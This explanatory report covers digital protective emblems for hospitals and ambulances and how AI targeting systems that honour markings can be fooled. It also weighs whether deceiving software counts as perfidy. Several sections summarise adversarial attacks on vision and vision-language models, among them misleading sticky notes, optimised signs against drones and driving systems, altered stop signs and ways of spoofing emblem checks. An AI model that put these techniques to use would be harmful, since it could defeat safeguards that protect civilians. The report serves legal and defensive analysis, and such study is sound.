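2. An authority, such as a government or a non-governmental organisation, signs an endorsement. This confirms that the public key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital is entitled to issue emblems. The authority can limit the endorsement to certain addresses, or cap how long each emblem lasts.
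3. The hospital commits to its main key in public logs that already record the security certificates of websites. It then cannot show different keys to different people, or later deny having used one.
4. A military hacker who has identified a target looks for an emblem and collects any endorsements that come with it.
5. His software checks every signature and every expiry date. It also checks that an unbroken chain of endorsements leads to the key that signed the emblem, and that the emblem stays within the limits the authority set.

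The result is a grade rather than a pass or fail. The highest grade goes to an emblem endorsed by an authority whose key the hacker's side already trusted. An emblem with a correct signature from an unknown key ranks much lower, and Linker strongly advises against accepting it without confirming the key another way. He allows such emblems for emergencies, when a hospital can announce a key but has no time to set up the rest.

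Choosing whom to trust is the hardest part, and Linker says there is no definite guideline for it. An army could start by trusting the keys of its own government and its allies. But a hospital on the other side will usually get its endorsement from the enemy government, which has a motive to endorse things that are not hospitals. Several authorities can endorse the same hospital, so an endorsement from a neutral organisation could help, but the ICRC does not want to become a central gatekeeper. D'Cunha and Vignati insist that no international body should authorise individual uses of the digital emblem, just as none does for the painted one.

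### Why the check has to be secret

If a hospital's own server had to answer requests to check its digital emblem, a check could alert the hospital, whereas looking at a painted cross through binoculars does not alert the people beneath it. An army could then put emblems on its machines and treat every request as a warning that somebody was planning an attack. Hackers who feared this would stop checking. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a draft list of requirements for a technical standard, therefore requires that nobody can detect the check when an emblem marks protection in war. It allows designs that fall short of perfect secrecy, such as one that hides the checker among a large enough crowd of other users.

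This secrecy makes it harder for a prosecutor to show that an attacker saw the emblem and went ahead anyway. Fainchtein and colleagues explain that a hospital cannot have a record of who looked at its emblem if looking is undetectable. At best, it could prove that the emblem was available and valid at the time. The attackers could keep a record of their own check, but they would have little reason to hand it over if they had ignored the result.

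### How far the project has got

The technical standard is at an early stage. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes internet standards, started on it in July 2025. Under the charter on the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* page, the group must first agree on requirements, then on an architecture, and only then on a way to look up emblems through the internet's directory of domain names. It had planned a final review of the requirements for November 2025, but Fainchtein and colleagues were still revising them in 2026, with new versions on 6 June and 6 July.

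In July the requirements were the only active draft the group had adopted, according to the IETF document list. Linker's specification and the architecture Jensen (2026) sketched in *DIEM Architecture Example* were still individual proposals.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, is preparing a technical report for January 2028, with support from the ICRC, Saudi Arabia, Microsoft and the chipmaker Broadcom. According to ITU's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems* (2025), the report will describe the existing work and propose next steps for the agency, so it will not be a finished standard either.

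The project's second phase, which ICRC (2026) had announced, was launched in Geneva on 9 July 2026, according to Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026). The partners include Switzerland, the ITU, Microsoft, the Saudi government and the British and Australian Red Cross. Swissinfo reports that testing and refining the prototype will take several years. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* argues that machine-readable signs matter more as cyber operations become automated.

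States will also have to give the emblem a legal basis. At a conference in October 2024 they encouraged the ICRC to keep working on the emblem, but they have not yet agreed to recognise it. The ICRC plans to discuss amending an existing treaty or creating new provisions once the technical standards are ready.

### Borrowed addresses and stolen keys

Liskij and colleagues describe two ways a dishonest operator can misuse a genuine emblem. He can give a military computer the network address that the emblem lists for a hospital computer. Or he can route the military computer's traffic through the hospital computer, much as a home router makes several devices appear under one address. In both cases the signature is correct, but an attacker who respects the emblem spares the military computer. David Basin, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote an early account of ADEM with Linker in 2021, so the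 criticism comes partly from inside the project.

An operator decides which machine carries a given name, address or key, so Liskij and colleagues propose tying the emblem to hardware. A neutral organisation would install a program in a sealed part of a protected computer's processor, and the program would add a token to every encrypted connection the computer opens. To check for the emblem, an attacker would first secretly break into the computer and plant a small program that connects to his own server. From the token, he could tell whether his program was running on the same machine as the sealed hardware. The computer would handle that connection like any other, so its owner would not learn of the check. In tests, generating the token took about 144 milliseconds per connection.

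This closes the loophole only while the planted program stays hidden. An operator who finds it can run it on a military machine and use the protected one to authenticate it. The method also requires special hardware in every protected device. Armies would also have to break into a computer to find out whether it belongs to a hospital, which is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's view that medical systems must be free from interference.

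Stolen keys are a problem for every signed emblem, and this one is vulnerable because researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such processors. A thief with a hospital's private key can sign emblems that pass the check for any machine. Fainchtein and colleagues require any system of authorisation to plan for this, for instance by cancelling stolen keys or by using credentials that soon expire. Both are harder in wartime. Cancelling a key works only if the hospital notices the theft and the news reaches the people who check emblems. Short-lived credentials need frequent renewal, and a hospital under siege may have no electricity or internet connection.

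### What a valid signature says about an ambulance

The IETF group's first standard will not help soldiers at checkpoints, because its charter excludes discovery by QR code, Bluetooth and other short-range methods. But suppose a later standard covers vehicles. On 1 March, a health ministry endorses a hospital's key, and the hospital issues one of its ambulances an emblem that is valid until the end of the month. On 12 March, an armed group forces the crew to carry four healthy fighters.

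An ambulance with a valid digital emblem can still be used to carry fighters. At a checkpoint, a soldier's handset gives the emblem the highest grade if the signatures are correct, the endorsement comes from an authority his army trusts, and nothing has expired. These checks can confirm that the hospital authorised the ambulance, but they cannot detect four fighters in the back.

The next table changes what the armed group does.

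| What the group does | Does the check expose it? |
|---|---|
| Paints a red cross on its own van | Yes, because the van has no valid emblem |
| Copies the ambulance's emblem to the van | Only if the soldier can tell which vehicle the emblem belongs to |
| Steals the hospital's key and signs an emblem for the van | Only if the hospital has cancelled the key and the handset has the update |
| Relays the real ambulance's signals to the van | Only if the handset measures how long the reply takes |
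| Puts fighters in the real ambulance | No |
| Persuades the ministry to endorse a vehicle for carrying weapons | No |

The relay in the fourth row works even if the ambulance has a tamper-proof chip that signs a fresh reply to every challenge. A transmitter in the van passes the soldier's challenge to the real ambulance elsewhere and sends back its reply. Precise timing can expose the relay. A radio signal travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if the ambulance is two kilometres away, the round trip delays its reply by at least 13 microseconds. Liskij and colleagues reject timing checks for cyber operations because the checker would have to be close by and the other side would have to cooperate. At a checkpoint, however, the soldier is already beside the vehicle and can tell the driver to wait.

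Timing would not have helped against the best-documented abuses of real vehicles and ships. The Tachibana Maru was a real Japanese hospital ship, and Japan could have signed a valid emblem for it while it carried soldiers and mortar shells. The UN cars that al-Shabaab drove into the Mogadishu base were probably genuine too, and a stolen car's emblem might have kept working until somebody cancelled it. By contrast, guards at Timbuktu could have caught the car that attackers had painted with "UN" because it would have lacked a signed emblem, provided they expected every UN vehicle to have one.

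Fainchtein and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for diplomatic bags, which customs officers may not open. Even a signed record that an officer checked the bag's emblem does not show that the contents are untouched. They suggest adding tamper-proof seals and a record of everyone who handled the bag, though the working group will not design either. Seals are little use on an ambulance because its crew must open the doors for every patient. The nearest equivalent is a trusted person on board, like the Spanish naval officers who travelled on hospital ships in 1917.

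A signed emblem could therefore shorten an inspection, because soldiers might no longer need to telephone the hospital to ask whether it had sent the vehicle. They would still have to look under the stretcher if they were worried about weapons.

### Beacons for missiles

Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, address a different problem, which is that the people who launch a long-range missile may never see the red cross where it lands. The researchers, who work at two German armed forces institutions, want hospitals to send out signals that the weapon itself can detect. They disclose in the journal version, *A next-generation protective emblem* (2024), that the German defence ministry funded the research.

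In the 2023 design, a hospital transmits a radar signal. An approaching weapon uses this signal and its own satellite-navigation position to work out where the hospital is, then checks a database for a protected site registered there. If it finds one, it sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital. When the tag responds, the weapon breaks off the attack, either automatically or after consulting a human operator.

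The hospital needs a radar beacon and a tag. The weapon needs a receiver, satellite navigation, a tag reader and a data link that works in wartime. Hinck and colleagues say armies would have to refit older weapons or stop using them. They also say a tag with its own power source can transmit from a few metres to several kilometres, depending on its surroundings. Even if the weapon reads the tag from two kilometres away, a missile flying at 250 metres a second covers that distance in eight seconds, which leaves little time to respond. If the weapon can't reach the database, Hinck and colleagues suggest leaving the decision to a person, but that also requires a working connection.

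One proposal would use certificates to expose false beacons and let an authority cancel the emblems of a side that misuses them. A typical certificate takes up one or two kilobytes and a simple tag holds about one, so the certificate would have to be smaller. The proposal suggests the ICRC as the central authority, although the ICRC itself does not favour having one. Cancelling all of one side's emblems would be a harsh penalty, because hospitals that had done nothing wrong would also lose their electronic mark. The law would still protect those hospitals, but a weapon programmed to look for the mark might attack them.

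Hinck and colleagues recognise that a signal that automatically stops missiles would be more tempting to abuse than a painted emblem. The misuse would also be harder to document, since nobody can photograph a radio signal and a drone may never report that it spared a target. An enemy could jam a real hospital's beacon, or an army could disable the automatic stop on its own weapons and blame a software fault.

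Their plan for people on the move is less convincing. Medics and wounded soldiers cannot carry radar beacons, so the researchers suggest putting tags on all hand-held weapons and treating anyone without a tag as protected. A fighter could gain protection by removing the tag. Every army and armed group would also have to tag its weapons, even though the tags would help the enemy find its soldiers.

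### Whiteflag's shared record

Whiteflag is a messaging protocol for reporting protected people and sites, dangers and emergencies to all sides at once. Users post standard messages to a blockchain, a shared record that is held on many computers and that nobody can alter without being noticed. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) proposes combining Whiteflag with other sources of information and with artificial intelligence that helps commanders judge how much to trust each report. One of the paper's authors is a Whiteflag developer.

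A clinic can post a message on a blockchain using a computer or phone with an internet connection, which is much less equipment than a radar beacon requires, but armies would have to feed the messages into their own targeting systems. Blockchain records show which account posted a message and that nobody has changed it since, but the message could still be false, and the account's owner still has to prove who he is. Hinck and colleagues consider blockchains too complex for this purpose, and doubt that software can settle a political dispute between enemies over whose emblem to cancel.

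Moving ambulances are difficult for Whiteflag because their posted positions are soon out of date. Devitt and colleagues acknowledge that communications in war zones are unreliable, which makes regular updates hard.

They also make the best argument for such signs, that many attacks on protected sites are mistakes. They cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military forces harmed civilians. Human error caused the vast majority, often because somebody overlooked evidence that civilians were present or took them for fighters. Pilots using infrared sensors, for example, may not be able to see a coloured marking. But information can also fail to reach the person who fires. In 2015 American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, although the organisation had given the military the hospital's location and it was on a list of sites not to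 be attacked. A signed electronic message would not have helped unless it had reached the aircraft's crew, or somebody directing them, in time.

### Does a sign make its bearer easier to find?

A painted cross is visible only to people nearby, but Hinck and colleagues estimate that some radar signals carry about 100 kilometres. Anyone on the internet could look up a digital emblem. An attacker would first need to know a hospital's domain name, but most hospitals publish theirs, and software could quickly check thousands of names and list those with emblems. Criminals who extort money from hospitals might also find such a list useful.

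Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, told Swissinfo that some people may have had the same fear about ambulances when states adopted the red cross in 1864, but that "the opposite proved true". More recently, however, Danish forces in Afghanistan advised their medics to hide the emblem because the Taliban kept attacking them. Devitt and colleagues also cite evidence that Russia and Syria deliberately attacked medical facilities. A clearer sign helps prevent mistaken attacks, but it also makes hospitals easier to find for an enemy who wants to hit them.

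Fainchtein and colleagues would therefore let each organisation weigh the risk and remove its emblem. Their June draft required only that a search no longer find a removed emblem. Under the stricter July version, nobody should be able to tell that the emblem was ever there, though a design may allow exceptions. This is difficult because an enemy may have kept a copy and can present it until the emblem expires.

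Another difficulty is that ADEM's public logs permanently show that an organisation has registered a key for issuing emblems, though they need not list the machines that an emblem covers. Whiteflag is worse, because a clinic that posts its location to a public blockchain can announce that the message no longer applies but cannot erase it.

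## How easily could an AI that honours protective markings be fooled?

An AI that relies on the marking alone would be very easy to fool. Software can estimate whether a vehicle carries a red cross, but the cross is no evidence that the vehicle is entitled to it. More accurate software would spare more real ambulances but would not expose impostors. Detecting them takes other evidence, such as the vehicle's shape or a list of known medical units, and any such check will sometimes reject a real medical vehicle. No field test of emblem recognition appears to be public, so nobody outside the armed forces can say how often military systems accept impostors or reject real medical vehicles.

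### What an image detector does with a red cross

A detector learns from pictures in which people have outlined and labelled the objects it should find. In a new picture, it draws a box around each likely object and adds a label and a score between 0 and 1. If it labels part of a truck "red cross" with a score of 0.93, the score reflects how closely that part resembles the red crosses in the training pictures. The score would be the same whether the truck was carrying patients or mortar shells.

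The designers set a threshold, the minimum score at which the system treats a cross as present. With a low threshold, the system detects more faded and half-hidden crosses but also mistakes more shop signs and flags for crosses. No threshold lets it distinguish a real ambulance from a good copy. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that some error is unavoidable in the language models used in military targeting, because they produce statistical estimates, not verified facts.

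Devitt and colleagues show a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, drawing boxes around tents and trucks in images of a mobile military hospital, and around the red crosses on them. If the box for a cross lies inside the box for a tent, a simple rule can conclude that the cross is on the tent. In separate trials, two companies tested whether software could recognise surrender. The published examples show a person with a white flag, another with hands behind the head, and two people with raised hands, separated from a rifle. Devitt and colleagues suggest that software could also track someone holding a gun, dropping it and then raising their hands.

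The paper is early work, with example images but no accuracy figures, and none of the examples involves a false emblem or a feigned surrender. A man who drops his rifle but keeps a grenade under his coat would go through the exact sequence the software is designed to detect.

Hinck and colleagues want drones to recognise wounded soldiers as well, from their posture in ordinary and thermal video. They propose training a model on footage from social media and military archives, and having the drone either prompt its operator for confirmation or block the bomb's release. Their sample images, taken from YouTube, show how hard this would be, since some are of wounded or dead soldiers and others are of soldiers hiding, who remain lawful targets. They say the software must tell the two groups apart, but they report no test of whether it can. If it spared everyone who lay still, a healthy soldier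 could escape attack by lying still.

### Why better vision does not expose impostors

A system that honours emblems can make three errors. It can miss a genuine emblem and let an attack on an ambulance go ahead. It can honour a false emblem and spare a lawful target. Or it can detect a genuine emblem but reject it as false because something else about the vehicle looks suspicious.

Suppose 10,000 vehicles marked with red crosses drive through a war zone, and 100 of the crosses are false. An AI that detects 95% of the emblems spares 9,405 genuine vehicles and 95 false ones. One that detects 99% spares 9,801 genuine vehicles and 99 false ones. The improvement is well worth making because it spares 396 more genuine vehicles, but it also spares four more false ones, and false vehicles still make up 1% of those spared.

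This assumes that false crosses are as easy to detect as real ones. False ones may be easier to detect, because a forger who expects a camera can paint a larger and cleaner cross than the one on a muddy ambulance.

To expose impostors, the system must also check for signs that contradict the emblem, such as a gun barrel or a route that no hospital has announced. Suppose this check catches 80% of the falsely marked vehicles whose emblems the better detector has found, but wrongly rejects 2% of the genuine ones. The results depend heavily on how common false emblems are.

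| False vehicles in 10,000 | Genuine emblems detected | False emblems detected | Genuine vehicles rejected | False vehicles rejected | Share of rejected vehicles that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,890 | 10 | 198 | 8 | 96% |
| 100 | 9,801 | 99 | 196 | 79 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 8,910 | 990 | 178 | 792 | 18% |
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 4,950 | 99 | 3,960 | 2% |

An army can't judge such a check without knowing how common misuse is, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. If only one marked vehicle in a thousand is false, almost every vehicle the check rejects is a real ambulance, but if half are false, almost every rejected vehicle is falsely marked. The share of false markings can also change, since an enemy who learns that a weapon won't attack vehicles with red crosses has more reason to paint them on its own.

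A rejected emblem does not have to lead to an attack. The system could pass the picture to a person, or soldiers could stop and search the vehicle. In the second row of the table, finding the 79 impostors would take 275 inspections, which may be acceptable. Firing on all 275 vehicles would mean attacking 196 real ambulances.

### Weapons that refuse to strike a red cross

In *AI in Weapons*, an Australian conference paper from 2018, Scholz and Galliott proposed building emblem recognition into the weapon itself. People would still choose the target, but the weapon would abort its attack if it detected an unexpected protected symbol, protected site or sign of surrender in the target area. Scholz and Galliott call this "minimally-just" AI because it deals only with what is forbidden. They contrast it with the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which would assess whether each attack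 was permissible, including whether the expected harm to civilians was proportionate. They consider that a much harder problem, with more room for fatal mistakes.

A weapon of this kind can cancel an attack but never start one. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues set out the eight possible combinations of what the target really is, what the operator thinks it is and what the machine detects. The machine changes the outcome in only two of them. It stops an attack when the operator has failed to notice that the target is protected, or wrongly spares a lawful target that the operator has correctly identified. If the machine misses a genuine emblem, the people under it are no worse off than they would have been without the machine.

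That is the proposal's main strength, but it holds only if operators stay as careful as before. Scholz and Galliott themselves warn that people who rely on more advanced systems for difficult decisions may lose some of their own moral judgement. An operator who trusts the weapon to stop itself might also spend less time looking for a red cross.

The obvious objection is that enemies will paint red crosses on things they want to protect. Scholz and Galliott call this perfidy, although painting a cross on a tank merely to keep it safe is improper use rather than perfidy. They reply that a false emblem can draw attention to its owner. A red cross is conspicuous, so surveillance can pick up new ones, and an army can ask the Red Cross whether it knows the site. They add that the weapon reacts only to unexpected emblems. If the targeting staff have already seen the cross and concluded that it is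 false, they can order the strike and the weapon will carry it out. The system would record that decision for later review.

This is a good answer for buildings. A red cross painted on an ammunition depot overnight might stop one missile, but analysts could then investigate and the army could attack again. It is a much weaker answer for a truck, which may have gone by the time anyone has checked. The Red Cross also has no complete list of authorised users to check against, because governments authorise their own medical services to use the emblem. And the exception for expected emblems gives the final decision back to the people whose mistakes the weapon was supposed to catch. If they wrongly decide that a hospital's cross is false, the cross will not stop the weapon from attacking the hospital.

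Devitt and colleagues consider a tank with a red cross painted on its side. They say software should recognise the tank's outline as well as the cross and detect the conflict. It could also compare the picture with satellite images of troops nearby, or check for the electronic beacon that a real humanitarian vehicle might carry. They are confident these methods would work but present no test of them. Even if the methods work, a van is a better disguise than a tank because many real ambulances are vans. The ambulance that carried the bomb at Kandahar in 2011 would have had the right outline.

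### Tests with misleading labels and signs

The closest public evidence comes from tests of vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sticky notes could mislead these models. The researchers photographed 660 kinds of object beside notes bearing unrelated words, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". They asked each model to choose between the object and the word, then repeated the test with the words covered up.

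The notes reduced the accuracy of 99 models that match pictures with captions by an average of 26 percentage points. Larger, conversational models varied widely. One small version of LLaVA, an openly available model, fell from 98% to 40%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 99% to 91% and GPT-4o from 99% to 97%. The largest LLaVA model tested still scored 85%, although the component it uses to process images scored only 34% on its own. A more capable language model therefore seems to help a system avoid being misled by a note. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

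Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested signs designed to change what a robot does. Their software searched for the most effective words, then adjusted the sign's colour, font, size and position. In simulation, the signs succeeded in up to 72.8% of attempts against a drone making an emergency landing, 81.8% against a driving system and 95.5% against a drone system that tracks objects. The tracking system mistook a civilian car labelled "Police Santa Cruz" for a police car. Printed signs worked at least 87% of the time against a small real vehicle.

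These results come from carefully prepared attacks. When somebody held up a sign reading "Proceed" in front of pedestrians, the driving system correctly stopped. It drove on only after the researchers changed the sign's colours. The attackers also knew the instructions the designers had given the model and could practise on it beforehand. An enemy might get the same opportunity by capturing a drone.

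A person supervising the system might not notice such a sign. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of stickers that mislead a household robot, describes an earlier method, SceneTAP, that uses a language model to place deceptive text where it looks natural to people. SceneTAP misled advanced models in physical settings.

None of these studies tested a red cross or a military targeting system. A model can pass the sticky-note test by ignoring the note and identifying the object, but a weapon that ignored the red cross and identified only the truck would fail to protect ambulances. Its designers have to make it respond to protective emblems while ignoring misleading labels. Training against misleading labels will not help it detect a false emblem that is a perfect copy of the real one.

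An enemy could also use paint to hide a genuine emblem from an AI. Scholz and Galliott discuss a 2017 experiment in which researchers put markings that resembled wear on a stop sign, and software classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign every time. Similar marks on a hospital's red cross might hide it from a weapon without anyone on the ground noticing. A pattern that people can't see might also make a weapon detect a red cross. Another team then ran the altered stop signs through a complete detector, which has to find a sign before classifying it, and it recognised them every time. The first team had cropped the pictures by hand, which made the software easier to fool. Scholz and Galliott conclude that no known trick would work reliably from every angle and distance and in all light, though they call for more research. The later success of printed signs on a moving vehicle makes that conclusion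 less reassuring than it was in 2018.

### Does the United States test for emblems?

In April 2026, Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argued that American test procedures for autonomous weapons fail to check for the red cross, the red crescent or the UN's markings because the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers and has no clear standard for measuring whether they do. The Pentagon does require a legal review of these weapons.

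Some of this is inference. Just Security says emblems "appear to be absent" from the training data or treated as background noise, but military training data is largely secret. The lack of a requirement also doesn't prove that nobody runs such tests, since a legal reviewer could ask for one under the general rules. The iHLS trade press report *AI-Aided Target Recognition Tested for Next-Gen Command Prototype* is consistent with the argument. It describes a US Army exercise in which software learned to identify old vehicle hulks as tanks and generate orders to fire on them. But a report on one exercise is weak evidence about the Army's testing as a whole.

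The article also links the gap to particular deaths, but with weaker evidence. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians after he loaded water jugs into his car. In November 2023 an Israeli missile killed a woman and her three granddaughters in Lebanon after the family also loaded water. Just Security suggests that software trained to find car bombs may have flagged both cars, but acknowledges that it is "impossible to know" how either target was chosen. The article does not say that either car displayed a protective emblem, so a test for emblems might not have saved anyone.

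It also mentions the American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, but says that the role of AI is unclear. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the strike killed at least 165 schoolgirls. An internal American inquiry reportedly blamed outdated data and human error, not the technology. Völkerrechtsblog argues that human error is hard to separate from the technology when software shapes the information people see.

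Aid convoys are a separate reason for testing. Software can mistake them for military convoys because they often use armoured vehicles, travel in groups, keep in regular radio contact and work from guarded compounds. Many carry a charity's logo instead of a recognised emblem, so a detector trained only on red crosses would miss them.

Just Security proposes a pass-or-fail test in which an algorithm must not recommend a strike when a protective emblem is present. It also proposes that commanders confirm, before using a system, that it can recognise the aid organisations in their area. The pass-or-fail test would catch software that misses genuine emblems, but it would also pass software that spared every tank marked with a red cross. A fuller test would add false emblems and genuine ones in suspicious surroundings, and report errors separately for each of the three cases. Just Security acknowledges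 that enemies may misuse emblems, and rightly says that this does not remove the duty to protect civilians.

### How machines compare with human sentries

A human sentry's main advantage is context. He can ask the driver which hospital he is going to, notice that the "patient" is wearing combat boots, or recognise a face, as police in Kabul reportedly did in 2018. A missile or drone usually cannot question the driver. Software could use some context if someone supplied it, such as a list of expected journeys, but would miss clues that its designers had not anticipated.

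People also seem to have been better than AI at identifying objects from the air, at least until recently. In tests reported in 2024, the Pentagon's Maven targeting system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and it did worse outside deserts. Those tests did not measure how well either recognised emblems, and the software has probably improved since.

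Machines do not get tired or afraid. A tired sentry may miss a red cross that he would have noticed when rested, and one who has just lost a friend may ignore it. Devitt and colleagues describe several hospitals in Yemen that the Saudi-led coalition bombed by mistake, although they displayed a red crescent and had reported their locations. Most of the attacks on hospitals there were short-notice strikes, which leave military staff little time to check lists of protected sites. A weapon that recognised the emblem might have prevented some of these attacks.

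Software is also more consistent, in that a fixed detector will normally give the same result for the same picture. An army can therefore test it on thousands of pictures before a war and count its errors, which would be much harder with sentries. But small changes in a picture can change the result, as the coloured "Proceed" sign showed, so good test scores may not carry over to an unfamiliar place or a new kind of paint.

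Neither a person nor a machine can recognise a painted emblem that the sensor does not show. A red cross at the same temperature as the white panel around it may be invisible to a thermal camera. Better software will not remove this limitation, which is serious for weapons that fly at night. Combining thermal and ordinary cameras helps in daylight. Distance also limits recognition. Hinck and colleagues estimate very roughly that systems can recognise painted signs from about 100 metres, which a fast missile covers in less than half a second.

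The greatest difference may be how far one successful trick can spread. A gunman who talks his way past one guard has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious or have heard a warning. If a thousand drones run the same software, a sign that deceives one will probably deceive the others under similar conditions. Burbano and colleagues designed each of their signs to work across many images, and the signs also worked in scenes not used to create them. An army can correct a whole fleet with one update, but only after it discovers the trick, which is hard if its drones do not report the targets they spare.

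Scholz and Galliott favour sharing the software and training images openly, so that poorer countries can use them and researchers can find weaknesses. An enemy could use the same material to practise deceiving the software. He could copy a red cross without it, but it would help him design subtler deceptions, such as marks that hide a real red cross.

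## Is it perfidy to deceive a machine?

Feeding false information to military software can be perfidy if it also misleads a person. Lawyers disagree about whether it is perfidy when it misleads only the software, and no court appears to have decided the question. The law on false protective signs is clearer, because the ban on improper use of the red cross applies whether a soldier or a computer detects the sign.

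### A convoy that no human checked

In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), White, Kwik and Velenczei illustrate the problem with a hypothetical attack. An AI surveillance system detects a convoy on a contested highway. The vehicles broadcast recognised humanitarian transponder codes, move like vehicles evacuating casualties, and have digital signatures that match entries in a protected registry. The system classifies the convoy as medical and recommends holding fire. A second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the classification. The convoy, which consists entirely of uncrewed carriers, then releases armed drones that kill or injure some of the defenders.

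Article 37 defines perfidy as an act that invites an adversary's "confidence", leads him "to believe" that the law protects someone, and is meant to betray that confidence. Much of this definition fits the convoy, whose designers imitated medical vehicles, planned to exploit the enemy's restraint, and caused human casualties. But nobody on the defending side believed anything about the convoy. Software classified it by comparing its signals with learned patterns.

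The case would be easier if an officer had read the label "medical" and held fire because of it, since the attackers would then have deceived him through his software. This could count as perfidy even if he were not one of the casualties. Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer, cites an example from a group of international experts on cyber warfare, in which a unit emails a false offer to surrender and then ambushes the troops who come to accept it. The experts considered this perfidy even if none of those troops knew about the email, because it deceived whoever sent the troops.

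### Must a human be misled?

Price argues that only a human can have the confidence that Article 37 requires. He discusses a case that divided the same experts, in which an attacker sends an enemy official's pacemaker malicious code disguised as an update from the civilian manufacturer. The pacemaker installs the code automatically, then malfunctions and kills the official. Most of the experts called this perfidy, but a minority said "confidence presupposes human involvement".

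Price sides with the minority, mainly because of the wording. An adversary is a person or a group of people, and nobody can kill or injure a computer. Both the American statute on military commissions and the International Criminal Court's definition of treacherous killing refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". That phrase is a strong argument against convicting anyone in those courts for deceiving only software, but it is weaker evidence of what Article 37 forbids, because the prohibition can be wider than the crime, as it is for perfidious capture.

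He also thinks a wider rule would be unworkable. Most computer networks are civilian, so military code has to resemble civilian code to escape detection. If fooling a security program counted as perfidy, states would have to give up many of their cyber weapons, and he expects they would ignore the rule instead. He compares software to passwords, which each army is responsible under the law for guarding.

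In *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025), published the year before she co-wrote the convoy scenario, Velenczei considered a weapon programmed to hold its fire when it detects a white flag, and an enemy who raises one in order to attack. She similarly concluded that an AI's capacity to be deceived in the sense of Article 37 was "highly limited, if not impossible", at least as lawyers then understood the rule.

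### Is holding fire enough?

White and colleagues read the article according to its purpose, which is to keep signs of protection reliable enough for soldiers to act on. On this functional reading, a system relies on a signal if the signal makes it show the restraint that the law requires towards protected people. The deception is perfidy only if the attackers designed it to produce that restraint and exploit the restraint to harm people. The intent that matters is the attackers', so nobody has to decide whether a machine can intend anything.

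This stretches the word "believe", though perhaps less than it seems, because a commander who orders a system to spare vehicles marked with a red cross has decided in advance to trust the sign, and the attacker exploits that decision. In Onishi's view, the law already tolerates a similar fiction for civilian disguise. Price could still object that the commander held no belief about these particular vehicles.

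The functional reading need not cover the pacemaker. As Price points out, the device installed the update because the update met programmed conditions, not because the law protected its sender. A system that holds fire because it has labelled a convoy "medical" is different, since its designers built it to apply a legal protection. This distinction would leave most disguised malware outside the rule, which answers much of Price's practical objection.

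Price acknowledges an awkward result of his own reading. If the official has to approve the update on his phone, tricking him into doing so is perfidy, but if the pacemaker installs it automatically, killing him with the same code does not break the rule. He replies that the rule protects trust between people, and that killing an enemy combatant without deceiving anyone does not damage that trust. This is less convincing for the convoy. An army that loses soldiers because its software spared a false ambulance will probably trust real ones less, even if no officer saw the false one.

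### The compliance paradox

White and colleagues warn that the more faithfully a system respects protected status, the more an enemy gains by faking it. They call this a "compliance paradox" and argue that if the law allowed such deception, armies would have a strong incentive to make their systems ignore protective signs.

The first part of the argument is sound, since a detector that recognises more red crosses will also spare more false ones. The second part is a prediction about how armies will behave, and White and colleagues give no example of an army responding this way. A ban would not make the software harder to fool, so an army facing an enemy that ignores the law would have much the same incentive to disregard the signs. The ban should have more effect on states that take legal advice. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, and a reviewer who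 accepted the functional reading would have to reject a system designed to kill by imitating medical convoys.

Even under the narrow reading, less of this conduct is lawful than the paradox suggests. Article 38 forbids using a false red cross even if it fools nobody. If the convoy's transponder codes are among the medical signals that the Protocol recognises, the convoy broke the law by broadcasting them. Using a false red cross is also a war crime if it leads to death or serious injury in a war between states, whether or not anyone believed it. An army that made its weapons ignore real red crosses would itself break the law, whatever its enemy had done.

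The paradox matters most when the deception uses no protective sign. Suppose gunmen lie still so that an autonomous drone will classify them as wounded and pass over them, and they then kill the infantry following behind it. If the drone sent no report, the gunmen may have deceived only software. Article 38 does not apply because they used no protective sign, and on the narrow reading Article 37 does not apply either. The functional reading would cover this case, which is a good reason to prefer it.

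Price accepts that armies might stop using systems that are good at recognising civilians, or relax their standards, if enemies could freely exploit them. He would extend the rule on emblems to images designed to look like an emblem to a machine. That would help with false red crosses but not with the gunmen.

Neither reading applies to an attack that destroys only machines, because the ban does not cover property damage. An enemy who fakes surrender to blow up a robot therefore does not violate Article 37. As armies replace soldiers with machines, more treachery could fall outside the rule.

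### False signs and patterns that only software can read

A person and a classifier would both identify a painted red cross, but other inputs can make software detect something that no person would. In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik describes a plastic turtle that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed. Google's image classifier consistently labelled it a rifle, even when they turned it around. Kwik also imagines soldiers wearing sunglasses with a pattern that makes an autonomous tank classify them as members of the ICRC. White and colleagues give the example of a radio signal that sounds like random noise but that software labels "medical convoy".

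The law covers false versions of recognised signs much more clearly than it covers these inputs. The table assumes that the war is between states bound by Additional Protocol I, and that each trick deceives only software and helps the attackers kill soldiers.

| Trick | Improper use? | Perfidy on the narrow reading? | Perfidy on the functional reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red cross on an armed vehicle | Yes | No | Yes |
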